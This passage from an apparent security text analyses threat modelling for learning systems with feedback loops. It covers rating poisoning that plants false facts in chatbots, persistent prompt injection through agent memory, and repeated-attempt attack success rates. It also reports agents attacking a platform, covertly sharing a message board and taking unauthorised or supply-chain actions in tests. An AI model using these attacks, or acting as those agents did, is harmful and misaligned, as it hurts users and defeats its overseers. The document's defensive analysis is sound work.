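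Two early attacks on spam filters fit a component list more easily, because tampering with training data covers both. The SpamBayes attack described earlier, from Nelson, Barreno and colleagues' *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, did not depend on a slow build-up. The group's follow-up, *Misleading learners* (2009), added an attack that gets spam into a victim's inbox, which is the spammer's goal in the running example.

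Large services have faced the same kind of attack. Google said that between late 2017 and early 2018, spammers made at least four large attempts to skew Gmail's spam filter by reporting huge amounts of spam as legitimate mail. Researchers had described vote gaming in 2011, so a component list from 2017 should have included it.

Microsoft's chatbot Tay is a better example of a list that missed a threat. Microsoft released Tay on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew it within a day, after users got it to post racist and abusive messages. The company said it had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had overlooked this one. However, users produced some of the worst messages by telling Tay to repeat what they wrote, which requires no learning or feedback loop. Tay therefore illustrates the risk of untested inputs more than the risk of changing state.

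### Ratings that teach a chatbot false facts

Companies that run chatbots may retrain them partly on users' ratings. Unlike the spammer, a user who wants to exploit this can only rate text that the chatbot writes. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) found a way round this limit in *LLM Hypnosis*. Their attacker tells the model to flip a coin and give a true statement for one result and a false statement for the other, then gives a thumbs-up whenever the false statement comes up.

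The coin flip makes the model about equally likely to give either statement, which is when a rating has the most effect. If the model never produced the false statement, the attacker could not reward it, and if the model already produced it every time, the reward would change little.

Hillel and colleagues tried this on Zephyr-7B-beta, a small open model, with 2,000 training examples, 200 of them from the attacker. One false fact was that a "wag" is an animal from the African jungle. The model chose the false answer to multiple-choice questions about invented creatures 5% of the time before the attack and 51% afterwards, or 65% if the attacker had added an ordinary question such as "What is a Wag?" to the coin-flip prompt. The test questions did not mention coins. The model's score on a general knowledge test stayed about the same, so a provider that checked only overall quality would not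 have detected the attack.

The false facts were much harder to plant when the model wrote its own answers. With up to 5,000 training examples, as many as 40% of them poisoned, the model returned to its original answers. When the attacker supplied 5,000 of 10,000 examples, 16% of the answers were poisoned. Insecure code was easier to plant. After the usual 200 poisoned examples, the model wrote the insecure version in 60% of its solutions, perhaps because it could already produce that version and training only had to make it more likely.

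These tests used a training method that learns from single ratings. With another common method, which learns from pairs of responses, the reported effects were about 11% on multiple-choice questions and 5% on open ones. These effects are far smaller than those from the first method, although Hillel and colleagues call the two methods comparable. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) describes a similar gap between the answers models prefer and the answers they write. After training on data with 10% poisoned pairs, the models preferred the attacker's response in nearly all of those pairs, but this carried over only partly to what they wrote for new prompts.

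Hillel and colleagues also built the rating logs themselves. A real provider might discard ratings from accounts that keep asking for coin flips.

The most worrying result is that the attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and diluting them with clean ones did little. In tests with false financial news, 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 clean ones led the model to choose the false headline 73% of the time, against 34% with no poison. In the simplified mail filter, by contrast, the attacker needed about 23% of the mail, because every honest message pulled the filter's centre back. Hillel and colleagues suggest roughly this explanation: honest ratings of recipes and holiday plans do not correct a chatbot's false claim about the stock market. If they are right, a provider can't rely on its many honest users for protection and would do better to limit how many ratings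 on one subject can come from a group of related accounts.

A STRIDE list for the chatbot would have a row for dishonest ratings, but probably not one for users who write the training text, because users seem to have no way to do that. Responses go from the model to the training log within the provider's own systems, and the shortcut that Jaal and Bahsi use would skip this flow because it crosses no trust boundary. The attacker can influence the text only through the prompt, which shapes the response that becomes training data.

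Of the attacks discussed so far, this is the closest to a threat that feedback creates. An analyst using the Intel method might still find it, since the method traces how control over one asset extends to the assets that depend on it. To do so, the analyst would have to record that the training text depends on users' prompts.

### Poison in an agent's memory

An AI agent with a memory has a feedback loop even if nobody ever retrains the model. The memory system saves information after each session and retrieves whatever seems relevant before the next. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, describe this with two equations, which in slightly simplified notation are

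M(t) = U(M(t−1), s(t))

c(t) = ρ(M(t−1), x(t))

where M(t) is the memory after session t, s(t) is the record of that session, and U is the rule for updating the memory. The user's request is x(t), ρ is the rule for retrieval, and c(t) is what the agent gets back. The first equation is a version of the state equation, with memory as the state.

Yang and colleagues joined tasks in office work, travel, banking and the messaging service Slack into 155 sequences of up to 60 sessions. The attacker adds one malicious instruction to something the agent reads, normally in the first session, and then does nothing more. A message might claim that the user wants all outgoing invoices forwarded to a certain address.

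The table shows results for the 93 sequences that stayed within one kind of work. The agent ran on GPT-5.6-Luna, and another model had refined the instruction for each memory system.

| Memory system | Runs in which the agent obeyed at once | Runs in which the instruction entered memory | Later tasks that retrieved it | Later tasks in which the attack succeeded | Runs with at least one later success |
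|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 19% | 98% | 93% | 44% | 71% |
| Graphiti | 4% | 100% | 31% | 9% | 30% |
| Letta | 26% | 96% | 72% | 46% | 51% |
| Mem0 | 10% | 77% | 72% | 21% | 40% |
| Memora | 25% | 99% | 93% | 30% | 67% |

With Graphiti, the agent obeyed immediately in only 4% of runs, but in 30% it did what the attacker wanted at least once later. Part of the difference arises because each run had seven or eight later tasks on average, which gave the agent more chances to obey. Even so, a team that tested suspicious messages by watching the agent's immediate response would have greatly underestimated this threat. Graphiti still did better than the other systems because it retrieved the instruction less often. Its searches return short facts about how things are related, and these can leave out the instruction even when the original text is in the store.

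The poison could also spread within the memory. When an agent acted on the instruction, the memory system might save a record of the action, and that record could bring the instruction into later sessions. With A-MEM, 63% of the later tasks that retrieved poison got at least some of it from entries the system had written or changed after the attack, so deleting the original entry would not have removed all the poison.

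How long the poison lasted depended on what else the memory held. In longer sequences that mixed all four kinds of work, the attack became less effective over time in every system except Letta, where it still succeeded on about 15% of tasks more than 30 sessions later. Yang and colleagues then filled each of the five systems' memories with about 50 sessions of ordinary conversation before the attack, and Letta was the only system where the attack had no later successes. The two tests used the same Letta design and differed only in its state.

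Other studies suggest that the problem extends beyond test systems. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) describes documents that caused ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to save false memories about their users, which the assistants could still use after the documents were gone. The attack in *When Malicious Instructions Persist* (2026) got instructions into memory in 74% of attempts on the agent OpenClaw and 67% of attempts on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. A defence in the prompt prevented many of these writes but gave little protection once an instruction was in memory.

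*MemPoison* (2026) found that filters that check each new memory entry become much less effective when the attacker uses entries that are harmful only in combination, or only after a later trigger. To limit poisoning, the provider could make the agent save and retrieve less, but *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found that the settings that expose an agent to poisoning also help it with long tasks.

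A component list would include tampering with the memory store, so none of this is a wholly new threat. But the usual wording of that row suggests an intruder who alters stored data, whereas here the agent's own memory system writes the data. *PerMIT* (2026) notes that memory shared between users can contaminate their sessions even without an attacker, which an analyst looking only for intruders would miss.

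### Whether one injection dies out

Retraining can also preserve the effects of an attack after the attacker has left. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) works out when the influence of a starting model disappears over repeated retraining. Hardt's loops have no attacker, but a provider can treat a poisoned model as a bad starting point and use the same results to estimate how long the damage would last if the attack stopped.

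Suppose a company retrains a language model each round on a mixture of fresh human text and text from the latest version of the model. If λ is the share written by the model, then

distance from human text after t rounds = λ^t × distance at the start

Half the original error is gone after seven rounds when λ is 0.9, but the error never fades when λ is 1, because the model then learns only from its own output.

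Many companies keep their old data and add to it, which makes recovery much slower because each new batch of human text is a smaller share of the total. If each round's additions are again 10% human text and 90% model text, and the original pool was the size of one round's additions, Hardt's formula gives about 1,500 rounds to remove half the error.

In other systems, the model's predictions affect what people do. A video site shows people more of the videos it expects them to watch, for instance, and so they watch them more. Hardt describes this with

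f(t+1) = [αf\* + βf(t)] / (1 + δ)

where f(t) is the model's prediction and f\* is the part of the outcome that doesn't depend on the model, such as the quality of the video. The strengths of these two influences are α and β, and δ is a penalty that the site applies to large predictions during training. Each round multiplies any error in the starting model by β/(1 + δ). If β is 1.1 and there is no penalty, an error grows by 10% a round. A penalty of 0.3 makes it shrink by about 15% instead.

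The site can estimate β from three successive models. If a prediction rises by 0.10 in one round and by 0.08 in the next, the ratio of the two changes, 0.8, is β/(1 + δ). The estimate assumes that nothing else changed, so an attacker active in only one of the two rounds would distort it.

Hardt shows that, with a suitable penalty, retraining settles on the direction of f\*, which he calls the stable signal, even if that signal is much weaker than the model's own influence. But a spammer who clicks the same way every week also produces a stable signal. Nothing in the equation separates these clicks from those of honest users, so retraining would settle on a blend of the two. The results are therefore reassuring about an attack that has ended, if the loop damps errors, but not about one that continues.

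A threat table would put all these cases in one row, "poisoned training data", whether the injection's effect halves in seven rounds, halves in 1,500 rounds or keeps growing.

### Judging queries one at a time

Evidence of probing often lies in the series of queries. A filter that checks one of the spammer's test messages alone has no basis for treating it differently from any other advertisement. Thirty versions of the same advertisement in one afternoon, all sent to an account that never replies to anyone, look much more suspicious. To notice them, the provider has to keep a history, which the limit on near-identical messages in the mail filter's table already requires.

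Suppose the spammer needs 200 tests to find a wording that works, and the limit lets each account receive ten near-identical messages a week. The search takes a week with 20 accounts but 20 weeks with one, and the filter keeps retraining in the meantime, so the early results go out of date. The limit is therefore worth about as much as 19 more accounts would cost the spammer. The questions in *FRAME* cover some of these facts, but the team still has to do the calculation.

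Researchers in image recognition have tested history-based detectors more thoroughly. Many attacks on image classifiers send thousands of slightly different pictures and keep the changes that help. A detector can store recent queries and reject any picture too similar to an earlier one. By 2022, such detectors stopped the standard attacks almost completely.

In 2023, however, Ryan Feng and colleagues showed that an attacker could test how similar the detector allows two pictures to be, then keep later queries just far enough apart. Attack success rates rose from almost 0% to almost 100% in several tests. The detector's stored history is itself state that an attacker can probe. A detector that keeps a separate history for each account has another weakness, because an attacker can spread queries over many accounts.

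History-based detection therefore makes probing harder for an attacker who follows a standard procedure, but it has not stopped one who studies the detector. The component list already includes probing, and feedback increases the threat because each test makes the next one more useful.

### State that nobody drew

A careful designer's diagram could have included every component that these attacks used. In July 2026, however, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that supposedly isolated agents had shared an unsanctioned message board.

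The board was state, since a message from one agent could affect what the others did later. It also created a feedback loop between agents that the design treated as separate. A team working from that design would not have known that the board existed, so it could not have listed threats to it. By the test at the start of this section, the list missed these threats.

It is only a weak argument for the other approaches, though, because a control structure or a state equation based on the same design would also have left out the board. Control-structure analysis has the small advantage that its table records each controller's assumptions. "The agents cannot communicate" would be a natural entry, and somebody could then test it on the running system.

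### Drawing the loop as an arrow

Supporters of component lists can reply to much of this that they can draw the loop. *A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems* draws the loop from application to data described earlier, and an analyst who sees the arrow should think of false ratings.

The model divides its four layers into 32 stages. A new stage begins where there is a significant change in who could attack, what they could reach, or how they could reach it. The feedback loop has no stage of its own, and its analysis is spread over three units: feedback collection, data sourcing, and an operational unit for integrating human feedback. The analysis of each unit can be sound while nobody works out what happens to a false rating as it passes through all three.

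The division into stages also affects whom the analyst suspects. For the alignment stage, where developers train on human preferences, the model lists preference evaluators and reward-model trainers as the sources of poisoning, and it classes the evaluators as insiders. The attacker in *LLM Hypnosis* is an ordinary user who reaches the same kind of training through the feedback loop. An analyst who examined each stage separately might vet the staff but overlook users as possible attackers.

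Some feedback loops don't follow the arrow back to the data layer. An agent that saves a false memory on Monday and acts on it on Friday completes a loop within the application layer. Probing also bypasses the arrow, as it bypassed the control structure.

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) addresses part of the problem by adding time to a component list. Chu divides an agent into seven layers and sorts the attacks on each by the delay between planting the attack and the harm it causes. In one category, an attack planted in one session causes harm in another. The planting looks like a normal write to memory and the harm begins with a normal read, so no single session contains evidence of both.

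Seven of the grid's 28 combinations of layer and delay had no published defence, and three of those seven already had documented attacks. Chu sorted the 116 papers alone, so the exact counts could change slightly if someone else sorted them. The survey covered work up to April 2026 and found no benchmark for attacks that cross sessions, a gap that *MemoryDojo* has since begun to fill.

A component list with the arrow and Chu's categories would have had a row for nearly every attack described above, so those who favour such lists are mostly right that feedback seldom creates an entirely new threat. But a team could still have given many of those rows the wrong priority or response. It might have relied on honest ratings to outweigh false ones, deleted a poisoned memory without looking for copies, or expected a poisoned model to recover in weeks when it would take decades. To avoid such mistakes,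 the team could give each loop its own row and owner. The row would need to record how long a false input takes to have an effect, how many such inputs one person can supply, and how quickly the effect fades once the inputs stop.

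## Whether randomness changes which threats matter

Suppose a tester sends the mail filter a fraudulent message, finds it in the spam folder and records that the attack fails. If the filter treats identical messages identically, the record is correct until the filter is retrained, and a spammer gains nothing by sending the same message again. But the provider might deliver a random 2% of doubtful messages to collect clicks on them. The tester would see the attack fail about 98 times out of 100, while a spammer who can keep sending the message all week has a good chance of getting a copy through. To describe this threat, the team needs both the success rate per attempt and the number of attempts the attacker can make.

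### From one attempt to a hundred

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, whatever happened in the others, then

P(at least one success in k attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With p at 2%, the chance passes one half at the 35th attempt and reaches about 87% at the 100th.

The formula requires the rate for the target under attack, and an average over many targets can be badly wrong. Suppose half of all users have a setting that delivers 4% of doubtful messages and the other half have one that delivers none. The average is still 2%, but the chance that at least one of a hundred attempts succeeds is now 98% against a user in the first group and zero against a user in the second, or about 49% for a randomly chosen user. The difference matters a great deal to a fraudster who needs one message to reach one particular accountant, but not to a spammer who advertises to millions of people, because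 2% of the spammer's messages arrive on average either way.

The attacker also learns from failures. After 50 failures against one user, the probability that this user has the 4% setting has dropped from 50% to about 11%. The next attempt has less than a 0.5% chance of succeeding, so a sensible attacker would move on to another user.

How many attempts the attacker gets often depends on how quickly the provider notices them. Suppose each failed attempt has a probability d of getting the spammer's account closed. The chance of a success before that happens is

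p / [p + (1 − p)d]

With p at 2% and d at 5%, a spammer with one account has a 29% chance of success, even if they never give up. Twenty accounts would raise that chance to 99.9%. Detection is therefore a strong defence only if new accounts are hard to get.

### Measured success rates

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so an attack that an AI agent resists once may work the next time. The best published figures on this are for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads.

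The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from a test by the security company Gray Swan. In March 2026, VentureBeat reported figures from the system card (safety report) for the next model, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 compares several models on a benchmark that Anthropic built with Gray Swan, British and American government institutes, and other developers. The benchmark has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, chosen because they worked on many models. The last column below applies the formula above to each one-attempt rate.

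| Model and test | One attempt | Many attempts | Formula's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan test | 4.7% | 63% within 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a computer screen | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 | almost 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, joint benchmark | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5, joint benchmark | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | 3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, joint benchmark | 3.1% | 20.0% within 15 | 38% |

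Only the last three rows come from the same test. Even in that test, the Claude models ran without additional safeguards, while OpenAI's public service may have included some.

Every measured figure is lower than predicted, as would happen if some targets were easier to attack than others. Attacks succeed quickly in some scenarios and almost never in others, as with the two groups of mail users. An attacker who learns from each failure could still do better than these figures.

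The chance of a successful attack can vary greatly between scenarios, as Anthropic's other tests show. An automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios and 14 computer-use scenarios, in which the model operated a computer screen. Against Opus 5 with extended reasoning and no extra safeguards, 0.56% of the coding attempts and 0.54% of the computer-use attempts succeeded. The attacker succeeded at least once in 13 coding scenarios and 1 computer-use scenario. If every attempt had had the same chance of success, those numbers would have been about 27 and 9.

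The published average of 0.54% corresponds to about 15 successes in 2,800 attempts, all in one scenario. A company whose use of the model resembled that scenario would face a rate of about 7.5% per attempt, nearly fourteen times the average. Anthropic considers the test generous to attackers because real attackers usually do not know the details of the system and risk detection with each attempt.

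The same pattern appears when researchers make far more attempts. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)? (2025)* starts from earlier findings on solving mathematics problems and getting round models' safety training. In both, the negative logarithm of the average success rate fell as a power of the number of attempts. When the average success rate is close to 1, this quantity is roughly the share of targets still unbroken. If a single target has a fixed chance of being broken on each attempt, its chance of remaining unbroken falls exponentially, which is much faster.

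Unequal targets can account for the difference. If the success rates were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average chance of surviving k attempts would be

∫₀¹ (1 − p)^k dp = 1/(k + 1)

so 1% of targets would survive 99 attempts. If every target had the average rate of 50%, practically none would. A provider that measures an average rate and applies the simple formula will therefore exaggerate the danger to its most resistant users and understate the danger to its weakest.

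A test in which no attack succeeds is also weaker evidence of security than it looks. With Opus 5's strongest safeguards on, researchers made ten attempts in each of 129 browser environments, and none succeeded. If the 1,290 attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, a true success rate of 0.23% would still produce no successes about one time in twenty. If attempts within an environment tend to succeed or fail together, the test provides closer to 129 independent observations, and by the same calculation as many as 2.3% of similar environments could be vulnerable. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says of its own alignment tests that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

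A large number of attacks can make a test seem broader than it is. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment with two automated attack tools. One found 7,132 working attacks on a small model and the other found 4,282. The researchers then retrained the model separately on each collection and tested both versions with new attacks. These hijacked the version trained on the larger collection in up to 19 of 40 difficult tasks, compared with 11 for the version trained on the smaller collection. The researchers suspect that the tools had mostly reworded a few tricks. Forty tasks is a small sample, but the larger collection gave the weaker defence in three of the four comparisons.

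They also trained agents to check whether each action served the user's request. After this training, ready-made attacks succeeded in under 0.5% of attempts on a public benchmark, but attackers who repeatedly rewrote their instructions over about 250 tries succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 difficult tasks.

Developers still don't routinely report how often attacks succeed over repeated attempts. In June 2026, VentureBeat compared the safety documents of four developers and found that only Anthropic's showed how the attack success rate rose with the number of attempts. OpenAI and Meta each gave a single score, and Google published no prompt injection results. Outside testers are starting to provide some of the missing data. In December, Gray Swan (2026) launched a public tracker that includes prompt injection. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI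 Models*, the share of cases in which an attack on an agent succeeded within 15 attempts ranged from 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3% for Nvidia's open model Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

An agent can also do harm at random without an attacker, and each ordinary use is then another chance for it to happen. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reported on 122 runs in which seven models tried to break into simulated networks. According to OpenAI, one of the models, GPT-5.6 Sol, took two unauthorised actions while looking for a way in. The conditions were unusual, because the agents had live internet access without explicit rules for using it, and the institute had turned off the model's cyber safeguards.

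In September, UK AISI found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Such comparisons need many runs, because a behaviour that occurs in 5% of runs has about a 60% chance of not appearing in ten runs.

### The argument over randomised defences

Some defenders add randomness so that attackers cannot predict the system's response. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, advise avoiding this where possible. They studied three defences for image classifiers, all of which start by adding random noise to the picture. The first, randomised smoothing, classifies many noisy copies and takes a majority vote. The second moves the noisy picture towards what its model scores as typical. The third, DiffPure, cleans the picture with a diffusion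 model, a network trained to remove noise. For each defence, they built a deterministic version that used the same noise every time.

A repeat attacker submits the same picture until the classifier makes a mistake. This weakness is called the Nag Factor, after children who keep asking until their parents give in. If a randomised classifier is right with probability p on each attempt, it is right N times in a row with probability p^N, whereas repetition makes no difference to the deterministic version. In tests with 100,000 noisy copies of each picture, randomised smoothing became less accurate than its deterministic version as the attempts accumulated, even with 100 copies per vote, the number in the original defence.

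The loss comes from borderline pictures. If the model classifies 55% of noisy copies correctly, a vote among 101 copies is right about 84% of the time, and an attacker with ten tries has about an 82% chance of causing at least one mistake. If it classifies 90% of copies correctly, ten tries will almost never produce a mistake. Randomised smoothing can also decline to answer when the vote is close, which would stop many of these attacks.

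Lucas and colleagues then tested attackers who knew the model and could calculate the best alteration to a picture. Randomised smoothing with about five or more copies was no more robust than its fixed version, and the second defence also did about equally well with fixed noise. The random version of DiffPure, however, classified 88% of attacked pictures correctly, against 67% with a single fixed noise pattern. Alternating between two patterns raised this to 83%, and three patterns matched the random version. They conclude that most of the protection comes from the cleaning step. That conclusion is reasonable, but the 21-point difference is large, and a defender who replaced the randomness with a single fixed pattern would lose that accuracy.

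Randomness makes a defence harder to test, because a noisy result can hide a weakness that a better attack would find. Some researchers therefore recommend also evaluating a deterministic version of any random defence.

Their argument is strongest for an attacker who needs only one success. The table below shows what it leaves out by comparing two versions of the mail filter. One makes a fresh 2% draw every time it sees a doubtful message. The other makes one draw for each wording and keeps the result until the next retraining.

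| What the spammer does | Fresh draw each time | One draw per wording |
|---|---|---|
| Sends one wording 100 times | 87% chance that at least one arrives | 2% chance |
| Sends 100 different wordings once each | 87% chance | 87% chance |
| Sends a wording that has passed once to 10,000 people | about 200 arrive | all 10,000 arrive |

With a fixed draw, resending the same message doesn't help a spammer, but a wording that gets through once will keep working for the rest of the week. With fresh draws, finding such a wording helps very little. A provider mainly concerned about bulk advertising should prefer fresh draws, while one mainly concerned about a single fraudulent message has reason to prefer fixed ones. The limit on near-identical messages in the component table would let the provider use fresh draws without giving one account a hundred chances to get the same message through.

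This is close to the original case for randomisation. Yang (2018), in *Using Randomness to Improve Robustness of Machine-Learning Models Against Evasion Attacks*, considers spammers who guess which features a filter uses and change their messages accordingly. Yang randomised both the training and the use of models, and reported better robustness on spam-filtering and intrusion-detection data. Lucas and colleagues also accept that randomness can hinder attackers who, like these spammers, must learn about a model through queries.

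The other argument for randomness is that it can support a proof. Randomised smoothing gives each picture a certified radius, within which no alteration can change the answer:

R = (σ/2) [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

Here σ is the strength of the added noise, and p_A and p_B are the probabilities of the most likely and second most likely classes under that noise. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the normal bell curve. If p_A is 90% and p_B is 10%, R is about 1.28σ.

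The classifier estimates these probabilities from samples, so the certificate may be wrong. Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson note in *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (2023) that certifying a radius of 4σ with 99.9% confidence takes about 100,000 samples, and up to one certificate in a thousand may still be wrong.

Lucas and colleagues acknowledge that the version with fixed noise loses the certificate, because an attacker who knows the noise can tailor an attack to it. In their experiments, such an attacker did no better than one facing fresh noise, provided the vote used at least five copies. An operator could therefore reasonably remove the randomness if good test results are enough, but not if they have promised a customer a certified radius.

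### Attacks on the source of randomness

If an attacker can influence the random number generator, part of w, the random term in the state equation, becomes part of a, the attacker's action. Any guarantee that depends on fair draws may then fail.

Dahiya and colleagues made a small change to a random number generator that caused certification to overstate or understate a model's robustness by a factor of up to 81. The altered generator still passed the standard NIST randomness tests at their default settings. The certification program would have performed every step correctly and still issued a false certificate.

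*One RNG to Rule Them All* (Prabhu, Gan and Ghodsi, 2026) surveys how popular machine learning software produces random numbers. A generator computes its whole sequence from a starting value called a seed, so anyone who learns the seed can reproduce the sequence. Some packages took the seed from the clock or used the same text as the seed every time. Predictable seeds matter most for differential privacy, which protects people in the training data by adding noise. An attacker who can work out the noise can remove it and may recover private data.

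Only two of the privacy libraries the researchers studied offered the unpredictable random number generator that this protection requires, and one of those left it off by default. As far as the researchers know, none of the frameworks tested its generators with a full set of statistical tests. Their own tool, RNGGuard, finds calls to random functions in a program and replaces the insecure ones. Checking the calls in advance slowed programs moderately, while testing the numbers as the program ran slowed them significantly.

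The order of training data is another random choice that an attacker can exploit. Suppose the spam score from the first example moved a fifth of the way towards new evidence after every click instead of every week. The score starts at 0.50 and receives five "spam" and five "not spam" clicks. If the "spam" clicks come first, the score ends at 0.27 and the domain's mail reaches inboxes. If they come last, it ends at 0.73 and the mail goes to the spam folder. A spammer would therefore wait and click "not spam" last, but shuffling the clicks before training removes that advantage.

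In *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021) found that an attacker could greatly reduce a neural network's accuracy by changing only the order of its training data. On a standard set of small photographs, rearranging individual items cut accuracy from 90.5% to between 26% and 31%. Rearranging whole batches cut it only to about 79%, and had almost no effect on a news story classifier.

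In a related attack, the attacker chose which genuine examples the model saw and when, which trained the model to respond to a hidden trigger. The trigger worked 91% of the time on average if the attacker could see the model and 68% if not, compared with 99% for a conventional attack that altered the data. These attackers need access to the systems that store or deliver the training data, which the spammer does not have, but a check of the data themselves would find nothing wrong.

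### Recording chance in a threat model

A component table normally has one likelihood rating per threat, which teams can easily set by imagining a single attempt. DREAD makes this worse by scoring reproducibility, which would lower the score of an attack that works 2% of the time even if a spammer can try it a hundred times. Suppose bribing an employee works 30% of the time but the attacker can try only once, while a certain kind of message works 1% of the time and the attacker can send 500. The attacker then has a 99% chance of succeeding with at least one message, so the message is the likelier threat despite its lower success rate per attempt. The table needs only two extra columns to show this, one for the success rate per attempt and one for the number of attempts available.

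The component approach is better suited to tampering with randomness, because this attack targets an identifiable part. But the mail filter's diagram has no random number generator, so none of its 61 combinations covers one. Even if the team drew one inside weekly training, the shortcut of skipping elements with no flows across a boundary would still exclude it.

STPA-Sec treats the chance delivery of a fraudulent message as a scenario and assigns it no probability. This is reasonable when an attacker has practically unlimited attempts, because even an event with a probability of one in a thousand is 99% likely to happen within 5,000 tries. It works poorly when attempts are few, since the analysis does not distinguish a 2% chance from a 0.0002% chance. The method is more useful for finding ways to limit attempts. For example, the "not given" prompt helps analysts identify a provider that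 never closes an account after repeated near-identical messages. Analysts can also record "the shuffle is random" in the column for each controller's assumptions, so that somebody can check it.

State-based models can include an attack's success rate in their transition probabilities. The 10% weekly chance of a breach from the degraded state in the earlier Markov chain could represent about five attempts at 2% each, and doubling the attempts would raise it to 18%. But a chain that gave every user the average 2% rate would predict an 87% chance of success after a hundred attempts, when the true figure is 49%, because it would not account for earlier failures being evidence that a user is resistant. The analyst therefore has to include each user's setting in the state.

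The rates also need frequent updating. In the computer-use test, Anthropic measured 7.14% per attempt for Opus 4.8 and 0.54% for Opus 5, so an analyst who kept the old figure after switching models would overstate the average rate by a factor of about thirteen.

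## Whether threats found in separate parts add up to the threats of the whole

One response in the mail filter's STRIDE table was to sign each new filter and check the signature on loading. Weekly training then signs only filters it has produced, and scoring loads only filters with a valid signature. If the signing key stays secret, these two guarantees mean that scoring never runs a filter that training did not produce. The provider can conclude this without studying the two parts together.

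Composition means deriving a guarantee about a whole system from guarantees about its parts. A part's guarantee usually has the form "if the inputs satisfy A, the outputs satisfy G". Such guarantees compose when something else in the system, or a known fact about the outside world, ensures every A, and the Gs together imply the property the owner wants. A feedback loop needs more care because training relies on last week's deliveries, which relied on the previous filter. The analyst has to show that the property held at the start and that each week's retraining preserves it.

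The signature also doesn't guarantee that a filter is current or unpoisoned. An intruder could reload last month's filter, which training signed, and a filter poisoned by false clicks still gets a valid signature.

### A privacy guarantee that a harmless step breaks

Differential privacy, the method of protecting training data with added noise, has a precise guarantee:

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S)

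D and D′ are training sets that differ in one message, M is the noisy training procedure, and S is any set of possible results. If ε is 0.1, adding or removing one message changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most 1.11. The ε values add up over repeated trainings, so if a message stays in the training data for 52 weekly retrainings, the total ε is 5.2 and the maximum factor is about 180. This protection is much weaker, but the provider can calculate it in advance.

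Now suppose the provider removes near-duplicates before training and keeps one message from each group. An attacker wants to know whether the private training data include a particular letter from a clinic. The attacker submits 200 copies of the letter, each with a different part changed, so that each resembles the letter more than it resembles the other copies. If the letter is in the data, it links the 200 copies into one group, and the provider might keep only the letter. If the letter is absent, all 200 copies stay. One private letter can therefore change 201 entries in the training set. The total ε becomes 20.1 and the factor exceeds 500 million, which gives no meaningful protection. The training procedure still satisfies its guarantee, but that guarantee is based on one person's message changing only one entry.

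Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this kind of failure in *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems*. They found leaks in components that filter training data, process inputs, process outputs or block queries, including some meant to protect privacy. For example, a filter that stops a language model from repeating its training data also reveals what the data contain, because an attacker can ask the model to repeat a guess and see whether the filter blocks the answer. The researchers used this to extract private keys that the model itself had not memorised.

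Such a filter is dangerous because it can let an attacker guess a secret one digit at a time. Suppose it blocks any passage of a certain length that matches the training data, and the attacker knows the text just before a 20-digit key in that data. The attacker can try each possible value for the first digit, keep the one that triggers the filter, and then do the same for the next digit. This takes at most 200 guesses, whereas guessing the whole key at once could take 10^20.

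Someone listing threats to the duplicate remover would probably include tampering and overload but would have no reason to include a leak, since the remover publishes nothing. This omission is stronger evidence against analysing parts separately than most of the feedback attacks described earlier, because a careful list already included each action in those attacks.

### Three malware detectors in a row

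If two checks run one after another and each stops 90% of fraudulent messages, only 1% get past both, provided that their mistakes are independent. If both checks miss the same messages, 10% get through, and an attacker who finds out which ones can choose to send only those.

In *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System*, Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues (2026) built a three-level detector to study this problem. Commercial antivirus products seem to work similarly, but their makers keep the details secret. The first level compares each file with signatures, which are patterns from known malware, and takes hundredths of a second. The second level is a static model that examines the file without running it, which takes a fraction of a second. The third is a dynamic model that classifies the file by what it does in an emulator. The emulator takes about eight seconds to produce its report.

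The group compared 37 configurations. In the standard one, the emulator runs every file that the first two levels have not identified as known or malicious. The others save time by accepting a file outright when the static model rates it very unlikely to be malware. Some also train the later models only on files that the earlier levels left undecided.

Ponte and colleagues attacked these systems with 700 malicious programs, adding bytes or content from harmless software without changing what the programs did. They defined four attackers with the same goal and abilities but different knowledge.

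| What the attacker knows | How it prepares its files |
|---|---|
| None of the detector's parts | Tests them on a publicly available model |
| The signatures | Avoids content that triggers them and tests on the signatures plus the public model |
| The static model | Tests them on the real static model |
| The signatures and the static model | Avoids triggering content and tests on both real levels |

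Attackers who knew more got more files past the complete detector. In the standard configuration, the signatures stopped about 75% of attacks by attackers who did not know them, but only about 25% by those who did. Some of the uninformed attackers' files were caught because content they had borrowed from harmless software triggered a signature. A provider that tested only with uninformed attackers would have thought the signatures about three times as effective as they were against informed ones.

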